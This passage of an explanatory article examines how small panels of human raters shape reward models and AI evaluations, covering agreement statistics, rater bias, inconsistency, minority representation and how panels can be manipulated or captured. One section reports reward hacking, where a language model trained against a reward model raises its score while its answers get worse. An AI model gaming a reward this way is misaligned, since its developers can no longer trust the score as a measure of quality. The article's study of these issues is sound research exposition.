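# Small panels of human raters in reward modelling and AI evaluation: how reliable they are and how they can be manipulated

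## How do a few people's ratings become a reward model or an evaluation standard?

Human raters compare, score or label the outputs of AI systems. In training, developers use these ratings to steer a language model towards the kind of answer that people preferred. In evaluation, they use them to judge whether one system is better than another, or whether an automatic grader is good enough to replace people. The raters whose judgements are combined into one result form a panel. Most panels in this field are small, often three people and sometimes two or one.

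Training a language model on human ratings is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. First, the developer trains a language model that can follow a user's questions. Second, the developer collects human preferences and uses them to train a reward model, which predicts which output raters would prefer. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model. For mathematics or programming, developers can also reward answers that a program has verified. They still use human preferences where no program can verify the answer, as with a story or a tone of voice.

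### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the developer samples two answers. Answer A is short and warm, and says that the two do not interact and the user can go ahead. Answer B, which is correct, is longer and more guarded. It says that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and make some of these tablets less effective, so the user should ask a pharmacist first.

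Raters' next step depends on the project. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA in which three to five people judged each pair of answers. Each rater chose a number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, or marked both answers invalid. The team dropped every item that anyone had marked invalid, then kept the three ratings that agreed most with one another. If those three lay more than two points apart, the team dropped the item; otherwise, it rounded their average to a whole number. If five imaginary raters scored the ibuprofen question −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, this rule would keep the first three ratings, average them to −1.67, and record −2, meaning that A is better. It would discard the ratings of the two people who preferred B, who perhaps knew some pharmacology.

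The verdict now has to become a training signal. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that links pairwise choices to scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Suppose the reward model first scores A at 0.4 and B at 0.9. The formula gives A a 38% chance of winning. The panel chose A, so the penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, 0.97, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. If the scores move to 1.2 and 0.2, A's chance rises to 73% and the penalty drops to 0.31. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten to both leaves it unchanged. This is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw reward score as an absolute measure of quality.

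The gap also depends on whether the developer enters the five votes separately or as a single verdict. With separate votes, a 3–2 split fits best at a gap of 0.41 (the logarithm of 3/2), which gives A a 60% chance of being preferred. With a single verdict for A, widening the gap always reduces the penalty, so only other comparisons and the limits of training keep it from growing.

After tens of thousands of such comparisons the reward model can score answers that nobody has rated. This is its whole use, and also how a small panel's habits travel. If raters across many items favoured short, confident reassurance, then short, confident reassurance earns reward on questions no rater ever saw. The language model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward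 model and train on the comparisons themselves. The raters' choices matter there just as much.)

Training a language model hard against a reward model can make its answers worse. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model against an unmodified reward score, and the score kept rising as the quality of the answers fell. After one pass through the data, a separate AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 0.1% of the time, after a correction for length, where 50% would mean no change. The preferences behind this reward model came from GPT-4 and not from people, so the result is evidence about reward models in general. It does mean that a rater's slight bias can grow in training, and that a rising reward score is not evidence that raters are satisfied.

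### The evaluation route

An evaluation can use raters' judgments directly, without a reward model. Someone first writes a criterion, such as "which answer would help this user more, counting factual errors against it?" The developer might then put 200 health questions to the new assistant and the old one, and have three raters compare each pair of answers without knowing which assistant wrote which. The majority decides each comparison, so if the new assistant wins 116 of the 200, its win rate is 58%. Someone also has to choose what win rate counts as a pass. If the question put to the raters has a right answer, such as whether a text contains a medical error, they supply reference labels instead, and the developer counts how often a system matches them.

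People are slow and expensive, so a language model now often does the grading, and the human panel only checks the grader. *CheckerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that write tools for finding faults in code, works this way. Three annotators labelled all 600 items in a validation sample, and the AI judge matched their majority label on 556. The human labels were used to justify using the judge and did not overrule any of the benchmark's verdicts.

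A small panel's ratings can be used to validate a much larger evaluation set. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) uses 1,000 pairs of customer-service conversations to test which AI judges deserve trust. The team told an AI agent to behave well in one conversation and less well in the other, and labelled the intended better one as the right answer without asking human raters. Two language models could veto doubtful pairs. Six volunteers, all employees or interns at the researchers' company, then checked 150 pairs in two panels of three. On the 104 pairs that survived the vetoes, the label matched the human majority 84.6% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 76% to 90%.

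The 25 models ranked on the full set scored from 36.8% to 85.1%. A judge that matched the human majority on every pair would score only about 85% against these labels, roughly the same as the best model. Scores above that level can't show whether a judge is closer to people or better at guessing which conversation the team had steered. The human check also covered only pairs from the first round of generation, while 230 of the 1,000 pairs came from later retries.

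### Small in which sense?

"Few raters" can mean that a project has few people in its rater pool, that few people judge each item, or that few people write the criterion everyone else applies. Discussions often conflate these, but the size of the pool is a poor guide to the other two numbers.

A large pool of raters can still supply only one judgement per item. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, obtained internal documents for the news site 404 Media that describe OpenAI contractor projects of more than ten thousand people. ChatGPT has also asked its ordinary users to pick between two answers, and Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presume that these choices feed a later reward model. But in many open datasets each rater judges a separate subset, so disagreement on an item cannot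 appear, as *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) similarly uses a mathematical model in which one annotator, drawn at random, answers each comparison.

The pools of raters used in evaluation are small. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 recent papers from the main language-technology conferences that used people to judge long AI-written texts. Among the papers that gave a number of annotators, the median was three; 32% used three and 20% used two. The other papers, 23% of the total, gave no number. None of the 284 papers had calculated in advance how many items it would need to detect a real difference. Of the papers that described their annotators, 13% used their own authors.

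Rater panels differ in size and in who serves on them. *RAVEL* (2026), a study of AI writing, hired 36 people with degrees, mostly in the humanities and social sciences, and had two of them score each text. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used three undergraduates, who each labelled 3,600 answers in about six hours for a $75 gift card. That is about six seconds a label, which is quick even for checking an answer against a known solution. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots, four of the five raters were among the paper's authors. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, checked its AI judge against one expert and used a second coder for part of the sample.

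| Work | People in the pool | People per item | What the ratings did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | over 6,400 | 3–5, cut to 3 | trained reward models |
| *RAVEL* | 36 | 2 | scored AI-written texts |
| Chang and colleagues | 6 | 3 | checked labels on 150 pairs |
| *Beyond Third-Person Audits* | 5 | 3 | checked an AI judge on 198 outputs |
| *CheckerBench* | 3 | 3 | checked an AI judge on 600 items |
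| *Flaw or Artifact?* | 3 | 3 | checked an AI judge on 3,600 answers |
| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 1, plus a second coder on a subset | 1 | checked an AI judge on 320 responses |

The size of the rater pool varies by a factor of thousands, but the number of raters per item hardly changes. *AltRA-Test* (2026) offers some support for using so few per item. It proposes a pass-or-fail test of whether an AI judge can stand in for human annotators, compares panels of three, five, seven and ten on six datasets with subjective material, and concludes that three are enough in practice. In six cases a model failed with three raters and passed with ten, though all six were close to the pass threshold. These results are reassuring for a verdict that pools hundreds of items, but they are much weaker evidence that three people would judge any single item correctly, and a reward model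 learns from single items.

The people who write the rating criteria are usually the smallest group involved, and the hardest to count. The 6,400 raters in the NVIDIA project followed guidelines written by one research team, which included penalising answers in the wrong language and checking whether code had enough comments. The contractors who manage the raters may also influence the ratings. Wang and colleagues noticed that raters from Scale AI mostly called one answer clearly better, while those from Translated tended to rate the two answers as nearly tied. They suspect that Scale AI's training may have encouraged more decisive ratings, though easier prompts in Translated's share could also explain the difference. The review of human evaluation by Mei and colleagues also relied on a few people's judgement. Four of its authors wrote the coding scheme, and the other three coders were judged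 against answers that two lead authors had agreed on for five papers.

### Reliability, validity and three ways to go wrong

Back to the ibuprofen question, where a panel has just preferred the wrong answer.

Reliability is how closely the result would repeat with other raters from the same pool, or with the same raters on another day. Researchers usually estimate it with agreement statistics. If new panels keep choosing A, the verdict is reliable. Validity is whether the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. If the aim was to measure medical soundness, the verdict for A is invalid however often it repeats. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem, in which a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

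Reference labels can also be wrong. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports that two reviewers rechecked 200 of its benchmark's labels. The model and the benchmark disagreed on 25 of them, and in 15 of those cases both reviewers found that the benchmark was wrong. Scoring the model against the original labels would therefore have counted 15 correct answers as errors. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), calling human judgement the gold standard in clinical work is "a pragmatic choice rather than a settled fact".

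Bias is a consistent skew in ratings. If it belongs to one person, such as a rater who always prefers the shorter answer, it is a rater effect, and other raters can dilute it. A bias that most of the pool holds is called a shared error. If nearly everyone mistakes a reassuring tone for competence, for example, adding raters only makes the wrong verdict more stable.

Manipulation means giving, commissioning or selecting ratings in order to move the result away from honest judgement. One contractor who has worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes choose at random and sometimes deliberately choose the worst output. Only the deliberate choice is manipulation, and the standard mathematics accounts only for carelessness, such as choosing at random. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a commitment level to the Bradley–Terry model,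 running from 1 for a rater who behaves as the formula assumes down to 0 for one who labels at random. The scale has no value for a saboteur who can tell which answer is better and picks the other.

A panel is captured when a party with a stake in its verdict has lasting control over its membership, instructions or pay. For example, the company whose model wrote answer A might also run the rating contractor and instruct raters to favour "direct, reassuring" replies. If A fits that description, it can win even when every rater is honest and careful.

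That definition of capture could cover ordinary practice, because a developer that rates its own models nearly always picks the raters, writes their instructions and pays them. Whether this is capture or just management depends on what the raters are there to do.

### What are raters for?

The philosopher Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers treat raters in three different ways and rarely say which one they are using.

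On the first account, extension, raters stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. The right rater is whoever would reach the same verdict as the designers, and designers may drop people who stray too far from it. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a clear example. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", settled edge cases with contractors in a shared chat room, and used agreement with their own labels as one test when choosing contractors. On this account, the designers' control over raters doesn't corrupt the ratings, because the ratings are meant to reflect the designers' judgement.

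On the second account, raters supply evidence about something the designers do not already know. If the question is factual, such as whether ibuprofen weakens blood-pressure tablets, the developer should look for expertise, and three pharmacists are more useful than three hundred volunteers. If the question is what a community thinks, such as whether a joke is offensive, the developer needs either a representative sample or people who are unusually good at judging public opinion. If one pharmacist disagrees with the rest, that answer is probably a mistake, and a majority vote can reasonably drop it. But if a community divides 60 to 40, that split is what the developer is trying to measure, and a majority vote turns it into 100 to 0. Trimming a panel to the three raters who agree most also hides the split.

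In the third account, raters have the authority to make decisions that bind the developer because of who they are, much as jurors do, rather than because they are likely to be correct. Coyne says that the raters must be a random or representative selection of the population, and that the developer must agree to let them decide. Raters lose the independence their authority depends on if the developer screens them for agreement with its designers or overrules them when they disagree. In his view, a developer that keeps these controls while claiming public authority for its raters is passing off its own responsibility as someone else's.

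Coyne recommends splitting the work by question instead of choosing one account for everything. In the ibuprofen example, pharmacists should judge whether the claim is true, and the developer should largely decide how warm the reply sounds. Reasonable people differ on whether an assistant should advise people about their medicines at all, so the choice there is between the developer's own judgement and a public body's. Under the usual single instruction, "which answer is better?", the same three raters have to judge all of this at once, and Coyne suspects that some of the disagreement among raters comes from their answering different questions.

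His classification is based on a few well-known projects' own published descriptions, so it cannot show what raters were thinking as they worked. It is still useful for judging what a small panel can do. Three people can extend a developer's judgement if they know it well, and they can give good evidence on a factual question if they have the right training. They cannot represent a population, so any authority has to come from the whole pool of raters, with every vote kept and the developer committed in advance to accepting results it disagrees with.

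## Would a second panel give the same result?

If three other people had judged the two ibuprofen answers, their verdict would have depended partly on luck, because a panel of three is a small sample of the rater pool. If 80% of the pool prefers answer A, two panels of three reach the same majority verdict 81% of the time. If 60% prefers it, they agree 54% of the time, slightly more than the 50% expected if each panel tossed a coin.

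| How the pool divides | Two single raters match | Two panels of three match | Two panels of eleven match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 52% | 54% | 63% |
| 70–30 | 58% | 66% | 86% |
| 80–20 | 68% | 81% | 98% |
| 90–10 | 82% | 95% | over 99% |

These figures assume that raters are drawn at random and vote independently. Two small panels will usually give the same result when nearly all raters agree. But if raters overall are split 60–40 on an item, even two panels of eleven will disagree more than a third of the time.

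A developer doesn't know how the pool of raters divides on any given item, but it could hire a second panel to see whether the result is the same. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends a similar approach, repeating the task at different times and in different settings and then correlating the combined ratings from each round. Because repeating the work doubles the cost, developers usually measure how much the members of a single panel agree instead.

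### What agreement statistics measure

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. Its weakness is that two people who barely look at the items can still agree often, as long as both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would match if each gave every answer as often as they actually did, but assigned the answers to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

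For example, two raters might check the same 200 answers for safety and agree on 170 of them, or 85%. If each rater calls half the answers safe, they would agree by chance 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70. If each calls 90% of the answers safe, chance agreement rises to 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and kappa falls to (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

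The drop reflects how few unsafe flags the raters share. When each rater calls 90% of the answers safe, each flags 20 as unsafe, but they flag only five of the same answers. A project that hired them to find unsafe answers would get two mostly different lists, even though the raters agreed on 85% of all answers.

When nearly every item belongs in one category, a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero, so a low value may reflect an unbalanced set of items as much as poor judgement. For the same reason, kappas from projects with different mixes of items aren't comparable, and it helps to publish the raw counts beside them.

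Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to panels of any size:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here "by chance" means pairing ratings at random from the whole dataset. Alpha works even when some ratings are missing, and it can weight disagreements by size. With that weighting, a split between +2 and +3 on NVIDIA's scale from −3 to +3 would lower alpha much less than a split between −3 and +3.

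Kappa and alpha normally measure agreement within one panel. *Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) defines a version for two panels, which compares each rating from one panel only with the other panel's ratings of the same item. In a perfect repeat, agreement between the panels equals agreement within them. If two panels each reach 0.6 internally but only 0.3 with each other, they differ as groups, perhaps in their training or instructions.

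How often raters agree can depend a lot on who is on the panel. Chang and colleagues had six volunteers, in two panels of three, check customer-service conversations. All six had read the same guidelines, and each panel judged 75 pairs of conversations. Across the six pairs of raters who shared a panel, agreement ranged from 56% to 81%, and kappa from 0.12 to 0.63.

Alpha was 0.45 in one panel (uncertainty range 0.29 to 0.60) and 0.24 in the other (0.09 to 0.38). That gap may not mean much, because the ranges overlap and the panels saw different conversations. The raters' confidence was only a weak guide to agreement. When two raters both said they were certain, they still disagreed on 15% to 32% of the pairs, depending on which two raters were compared.

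None of this is visible in the final labels, because three votes between two options always produce a majority. The panels were unanimous on 51% of the pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random voting.

On average, two raters in a panel agreed 67.6% of the time. If the six raters are typical of their pool and vote independently, a new panel of three would reproduce the original majority on roughly 68% to 81% of the pairs. The figure would be 68% if all the disagreement came from pairs that are pure toss-ups, and 81% if every pair were equally hard. Before any filtering, the team's machine-made labels matched the human majority on 73% of the same 150 pairs, so a second human panel might not have done any better.

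### From one rater to a panel

Low agreement between individuals doesn't condemn their average. Suppose part of the variation in one rater's scores comes from real differences between the items, as the pool sees them, and the rest is that person's own error. The reliability of a single rater, ρ, is the share that comes from the items. Averaging K raters leaves this share alone and divides the error variance by K. A little algebra then gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

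reliability of K raters = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

If a single rater's reliability is 0.4, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.67, and the average of ten has 0.87. If we use Chang and colleagues' pooled alpha of 0.35 as the single-rater reliability, the average of three votes has a reliability of about 0.62, and passing 0.8 would take eight raters.

The relevant number depends on how the developer uses the ratings. If a reward model trains on the average of three scores, it is the three-rater figure. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) calls this kind of figure "the correct unit of reliability for aggregated human annotations" in its subtitle. If each item has a single rating, as in many open preference datasets, the relevant figure is 0.4.

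The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable, meaning that new raters are as reliable as the old ones and equally correlated with everyone else. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to five AI judges from different companies and treats the answer as an upper bound because they are not interchangeable. The same caution applies to a human panel that mixes pharmacists with volunteers.

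The phrase "as the pool sees them" points to a bigger limitation, which is that the formula counts a mistake that raters share as signal. If every rater is swayed by a confident tone, their scores move together, ρ goes up, and the formula gives the panel a higher reliability.

To see what common mistakes cost, one needs the correlation between raters' errors, measured against correct answers. Suppose each rater's error has variance σ² and any two raters' errors correlate at ρ. The average error of K raters then has variance σ²(1 + (K − 1)ρ)/K. A panel of fully independent raters would match that variance with only this many people:

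effective number of raters = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

When the correlation between raters' errors is 0.3, a panel of ten is as reliable as 2.7 independent raters, and a panel of three is as reliable as 1.9. An unlimited number of raters would be only as reliable as 3.3 independent ones.

The two formulas look alike, but ρ is the correlation between ratings in Spearman–Brown, where higher is better, and the correlation between errors in the effective number, where higher is worse. A developer can estimate the correlation between ratings from the ratings alone, but to estimate the correlation between errors it also needs to know which answers were right.

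### More items do not replace more raters

When an evaluation pools hundreds of items, raters' mistakes on individual ones mostly cancel out, but a rater's bias towards one system doesn't, because they bring it to every item.

Return to the 200 health questions on which three raters compared a new assistant with an old one. Count every vote separately this time, and suppose that 58% favour the new assistant. Write each vote as 1 if rater r preferred the new assistant on question i, and 0 if not:

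vote = μ + a(r) + b(i) + e(r,i)

- μ is the win rate that the whole pool would give over every question of this kind.
- a(r) is the rater's leaning between the two systems. Someone with a weakness for short answers might choose the new assistant 66% of the time where the pool chooses it 58%. Its standard deviation across raters is τ.
- b(i) is the question's own effect, since the new assistant may be better on drug doses and worse on diets. Its standard deviation is ω.
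- e(r,i) is whatever remains, such as a misreading or one rater's reaction to one answer. Its standard deviation is ε.

The measured win rate averages K leanings, N question effects and N × K leftovers. If these are independent, each average has the variance of one draw divided by the number of draws:

variance of the measured difference = τ²/K + ω²/N + ε²/(NK)

N appears nowhere in τ²/K. However many questions the developer adds, the variance never falls below that term.

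An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose raters' personal win rates have a standard deviation of eight percentage points, so τ² = 0.0064, and that ω² = 0.08 and ε² = 0.157. The three add up to the variance of a single vote when votes split 58–42.

| Raters | Questions | τ²/K | ω²/N | ε²/(NK) | 95% range for the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 0.0021 | 0.0004 | 0.0003 | 48% to 68% |
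| 3 | 2,000 | 0.0021 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 | 49% to 67% |
| 12 | 50 | 0.0005 | 0.0016 | 0.0003 | 48% to 68% |
| 12 | 200 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 52% to 64% |

With three raters, asking ten times as many questions barely narrows the range, and a tie at 50% remains possible. With twelve raters and the original 200 questions, the new assistant is ahead. An analyst who treated the three raters' 600 votes as if they came from 600 different people would report a range of 53% to 63% and claim a clear win without enough evidence. Even the range that accounts for differences between raters is too narrow in practice, because it assumes that τ, the spread between raters, is known, and three raters are too few to estimate it.

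The formula fits a project in which every rater judges every item. If the developer shares the items out evenly among a larger pool, the raters' leanings average over the whole pool, and the divisor under τ² becomes roughly the pool's size. NVIDIA, with 6,400 raters, could assign three to each item and still have almost no individual leaning in the overall result, provided that no rater judged far more than their share.

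If the only question is whether these three people prefer the new assistant, τ drops out, because they don't have to represent a wider pool. That would suit a developer whose raters are its own designers, judging for themselves, but not a claim about what users prefer.

### What the experiments found about raters and items

With a fixed budget, a developer can buy more items or more ratings per item, and the research gives conflicting advice. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) favoured more items in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. At Google, they had professional translators, seven for English–German and six for English–Chinese, mark errors in the output of 15 and 13 translation systems respectively. Three translators rated each document.

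The team then drew subsets of these ratings to imitate repeated studies. A repeat counted as stable only if it put every pair of systems that had differed significantly the first time in the same order. Collecting one rating per document gave more stable rankings than collecting two ratings per document on half as many documents.

The variance formula explains this. The same six or seven translators shared the work either way, so rating each document twice did not change the leaning term. The total number of ratings was fixed, so ε²/(NK) did not change either. But halving the number of documents doubled ω²/N, so the total variance rose.

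When the same translator rated every system's version of a document, stability in English–German was about twice as high as when the team assigned outputs without this constraint. A harsh rater is then harsh on all the systems, so the harshness cancels out when the analyst compares them. Rescaling each rater's scores afterwards also helped, but mostly in studies that had not assigned outputs this way.

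The same data also show that raters who often disagree about single documents can still largely agree on how systems rank overall. On individual documents, the rank correlation between two translators' orderings of the systems averaged 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. Over all the documents that both had rated, it rose to 0.69 and 0.85. A ranking of systems can therefore be reliable even when raters disagree about single items enough to spoil the training labels for a reward model.

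Riley and colleagues limit their advice to conditions like theirs. Their raters were trained experts with detailed guidelines, and no item had more than three ratings. They also point out that a ranking could be stable and still be wrong.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a different task. They studied questions on which people legitimately differ, such as how offensive a post is, and models whose answers should match what people say about each item. No public dataset had enough ratings per item, so they fitted statistical distributions to existing ratings and simulated more. They also simulated two models, one with answers drawn from the same distribution as the human ratings and one with answers drawn from a slightly distorted version, and counted how many ratings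 it took to tell the two apart.

For many common measures, five to ten ratings per item were not enough. With 1,000 items, it took at least 25 raters per item to detect the difference between two models in mean absolute error (the average distance between a model's score and the raters' mean score). When the measure only counted which model came closer on each item, adding items helped more than adding raters. This is because if a few different raters shift an item's mean slightly, each model's distance from it changes, but usually the same model is still closer.

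Those simulations treated every rating as coming from a new person, which Homan and colleagues list as a limitation. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, removes that assumption. It uses DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. DICES is one of very few datasets in which every rater judged every item and kept the same identifier throughout.

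Their experiment resampled these real ratings in two ways. The first drew a set of raters and kept the same set for every conversation. The second drew new raters for each conversation, as if nobody had a rating style that carried over. In both, the program built a good model from the human ratings and a worse one by changing 30% of its responses at random, then repeated the comparison 1,000 times. It computed a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

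| Measure | Total ratings | p-value, raters tracked | p-value, not tracked | Raters per item, tracked | Raters per item, not tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the most common label | 5,000 | 0.045 | 0.019 | 40 | 40 |
| Mean absolute error | 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.020 | 100 | 40 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance (compares the full spread of labels) | 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.026 | 100 | 40 |

Each row gives the smallest total number of ratings at which the difference became significant, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that total. Ignoring who the raters were made every result look more certain than it was. The best layouts also used many raters on very few conversations. At 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations.

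The table understates the problem of ignoring raters' identities, because all three results stay below 0.05 either way. When the worse model differed in 20% of its responses instead of 30%, accuracy reached significance at 25,000 ratings if the program ignored identities, but not even at 50,000 if it tracked them.

Working in batches had a similar effect. In a dataset of social media comments, the same raters labelled 20 comments at a time, and accounting for these batches raised the number of ratings needed for accuracy from 500 to 2,500. But one rater per comment was best for accuracy with or without batches, so forty or a hundred raters per item is not a general rule.

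These numbers of raters are also rough. Above ten raters, the experiment increased the number in steps of about 20, and it sometimes counted the same people repeatedly because there weren't enough real raters. The worse model differed from the better one by random changes rather than by a style that some people like and others dislike, so τ for two real assistants could be larger or smaller than in this experiment.

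The advice from these studies differs partly because the number of raters needed per item depends on what the developer is measuring. For ranking systems by their average score, Riley and colleagues' result supports using more items, and the variance formula supports spreading them over as many people as possible. To measure how closely a model matches people's opinions on each item, the developer needs many raters per item, because the panel first has to establish those opinions. Three raters per item can be enough for ranking if enough different people take turns, but they are far too few to describe the opinions of a divided public.

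### Raters who contradict themselves

A second panel can also be the same people rating the same items on another day. If they change their answers, some of the disagreement between them reflects their own inconsistency rather than differences of opinion.

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. The answers correlated so weakly that many respondents seemed to have no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some AI ratings also reflect no settled opinion. They looked for raters who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once in two public datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful a request is. They counted a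 gap of 15 points or more between a rater's scores as an inconsistency.

In PRISM, 136 of 683 repeated or near-repeated pairs (20%) were inconsistent, compared with 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a request for ways to override a reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

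The team sorted 44 inconsistent PRISM cases, in which the prompt, reply and model were all identical, by probable cause. They attributed 25 to the rater having no real preference, as with the greeting. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. The team attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view. These counts cover only inconsistent cases, not all ratings, and the researchers judged the causes by reading each case themselves.

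The result most relevant to small panels comes from PluriHarms, where removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. If the contradictions were random, they would fall into the leftover term of the variance formula and shrink as ratings accumulated, but inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm scores. Raters who were more consistent than the median scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and the correlation across raters between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65.

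That strong pattern has more than one possible explanation. Someone who scores every request near 100 has almost no room to contradict themselves, so part of the correlation may come from how people use the scale rather than how carefully they judge. Removing raters for any reason also flips some close votes, so the 18.6% may not all come from inconsistency. Still, the figure shows that one reasonable-sounding cleaning rule can change nearly one safety label in five.

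Claims about how common inconsistency is need similar care. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own repeated pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine rather than limited to a few bad raters. But only 20% of all repeated pairs were inconsistent, so the raters with the highest rates must have had few repeats each. These figures imply that the less consistent half of the raters account for at most 241 of the 683 pairs, so the median is based on little evidence about each rater.

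In PluriHarms, the median and the overall rate are nearly the same, at 37% and 36%. But 392 of those 673 comparisons involved requests that the team itself judged to differ in harmfulness, so some gap between the scores was warranted. On the three pairs of requests that meant the same thing, the scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 17%. Context could explain part of the remaining differences, since a plain greeting may deserve a score of 50 next to a warmer one and 100 next to a rude one.

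Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which suggests that carelessness alone doesn't explain them. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. A developer therefore can't use a questionnaire to screen raters for consistency before hiring, and has to measure it by having them rate some items more than once.

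Consistency also doesn't prove validity. If one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative and another consistently takes it to mean comforting, both would pass every repeat test, but their ratings would measure different things. A rater who gives everything 100 would pass too. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this limit and recommend other methods for finding such differences, including interviews about how raters understood the instructions.

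Inconsistent ratings can still be useful. If someone chooses answer A three times out of four, that may accurately reflect a weak preference, and the authors agree that a developer can reasonably train on it. A developer that discards every inconsistent rater may be left with those who hold the most rigid views or pay the least attention to detail.

Ghafouri and colleagues also don't claim that all preference data has this problem, and they expect raters to be more stable when one answer is clearly better. They leave open whether dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves a reward model. Until someone tests that, their results support measuring inconsistency more strongly than they support removing inconsistent raters.

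To measure how consistent each rater is, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items. A developer can also reword some of the repeated items or swap the order of the two answers. Even a few dozen repeats help to interpret a low kappa. If raters contradict themselves about as often as they contradict one another, most of the disagreement is noise, and more ratings or clearer instructions should reduce it. If each rater gives the same verdict again but the raters still disagree with one another, they hold different views or read the instructions differently, and the result depends on which raters the developer hired.

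## Does it matter who is on the panel?

Suppose half of a rater pool likes an assistant to mention faith when someone is in distress, and the other half would rather it didn't. A developer randomly draws two panels of five from this pool. By chance, the first panel has four members who like mentions of faith, and the second has only one. Both panels compare the same pairs of answers, and in each pair only answer A mentions prayer.

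| User's message | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| "My father died last week" | A, by 4–1 | B, by 4–1 |
| "My daughter starts chemotherapy tomorrow" | A, by 3–2 | B, by 3–2 |
| "I lost my job and can't sleep" | A, by 4–1 | B, by 4–1 |

Two panels drawn in the same way from the same pool can reach opposite verdicts even when every rater votes honestly. If the pool is split evenly between two sides, 38% of random panels of five will have at least four members from one side. Suppose one panel has four members from one side and another has four from the other. If each person votes with their own side 80% of the time, the two panels will reach opposite verdicts on 74% of the items that the sides disagree about.

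Each panel has the same leaning on every item, so a reward model trained on its votes would consistently favour one half's taste. The two panels would still agree on matters unrelated to religion, such as whether an answer got the user's name wrong.

### Small panels and minorities

If 20% of a pool holds a minority view, the chance that a random panel of K people includes none of them is 0.8 to the power K.

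| Panel size | No minority members | Some, but fewer than half | More than half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 5 | 33% | 61% | 6% |
| 11 | 9% | 90% | 1% |

If a minority makes up 20% of the rater pool, a developer needs to draw 14 raters at random for a 95% chance of including at least one minority member. Under majority voting, larger panels reach the minority's verdict less often, even though they are more likely to include minority members. If the minority always disagrees with everyone else, its verdict wins on 10% of items with panels of three and on only 1% with panels of eleven. Keeping every vote, rather than just the majority verdict, avoids this because the minority then supplies about 20% of the votes at any panel size.

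### Groups and individuals

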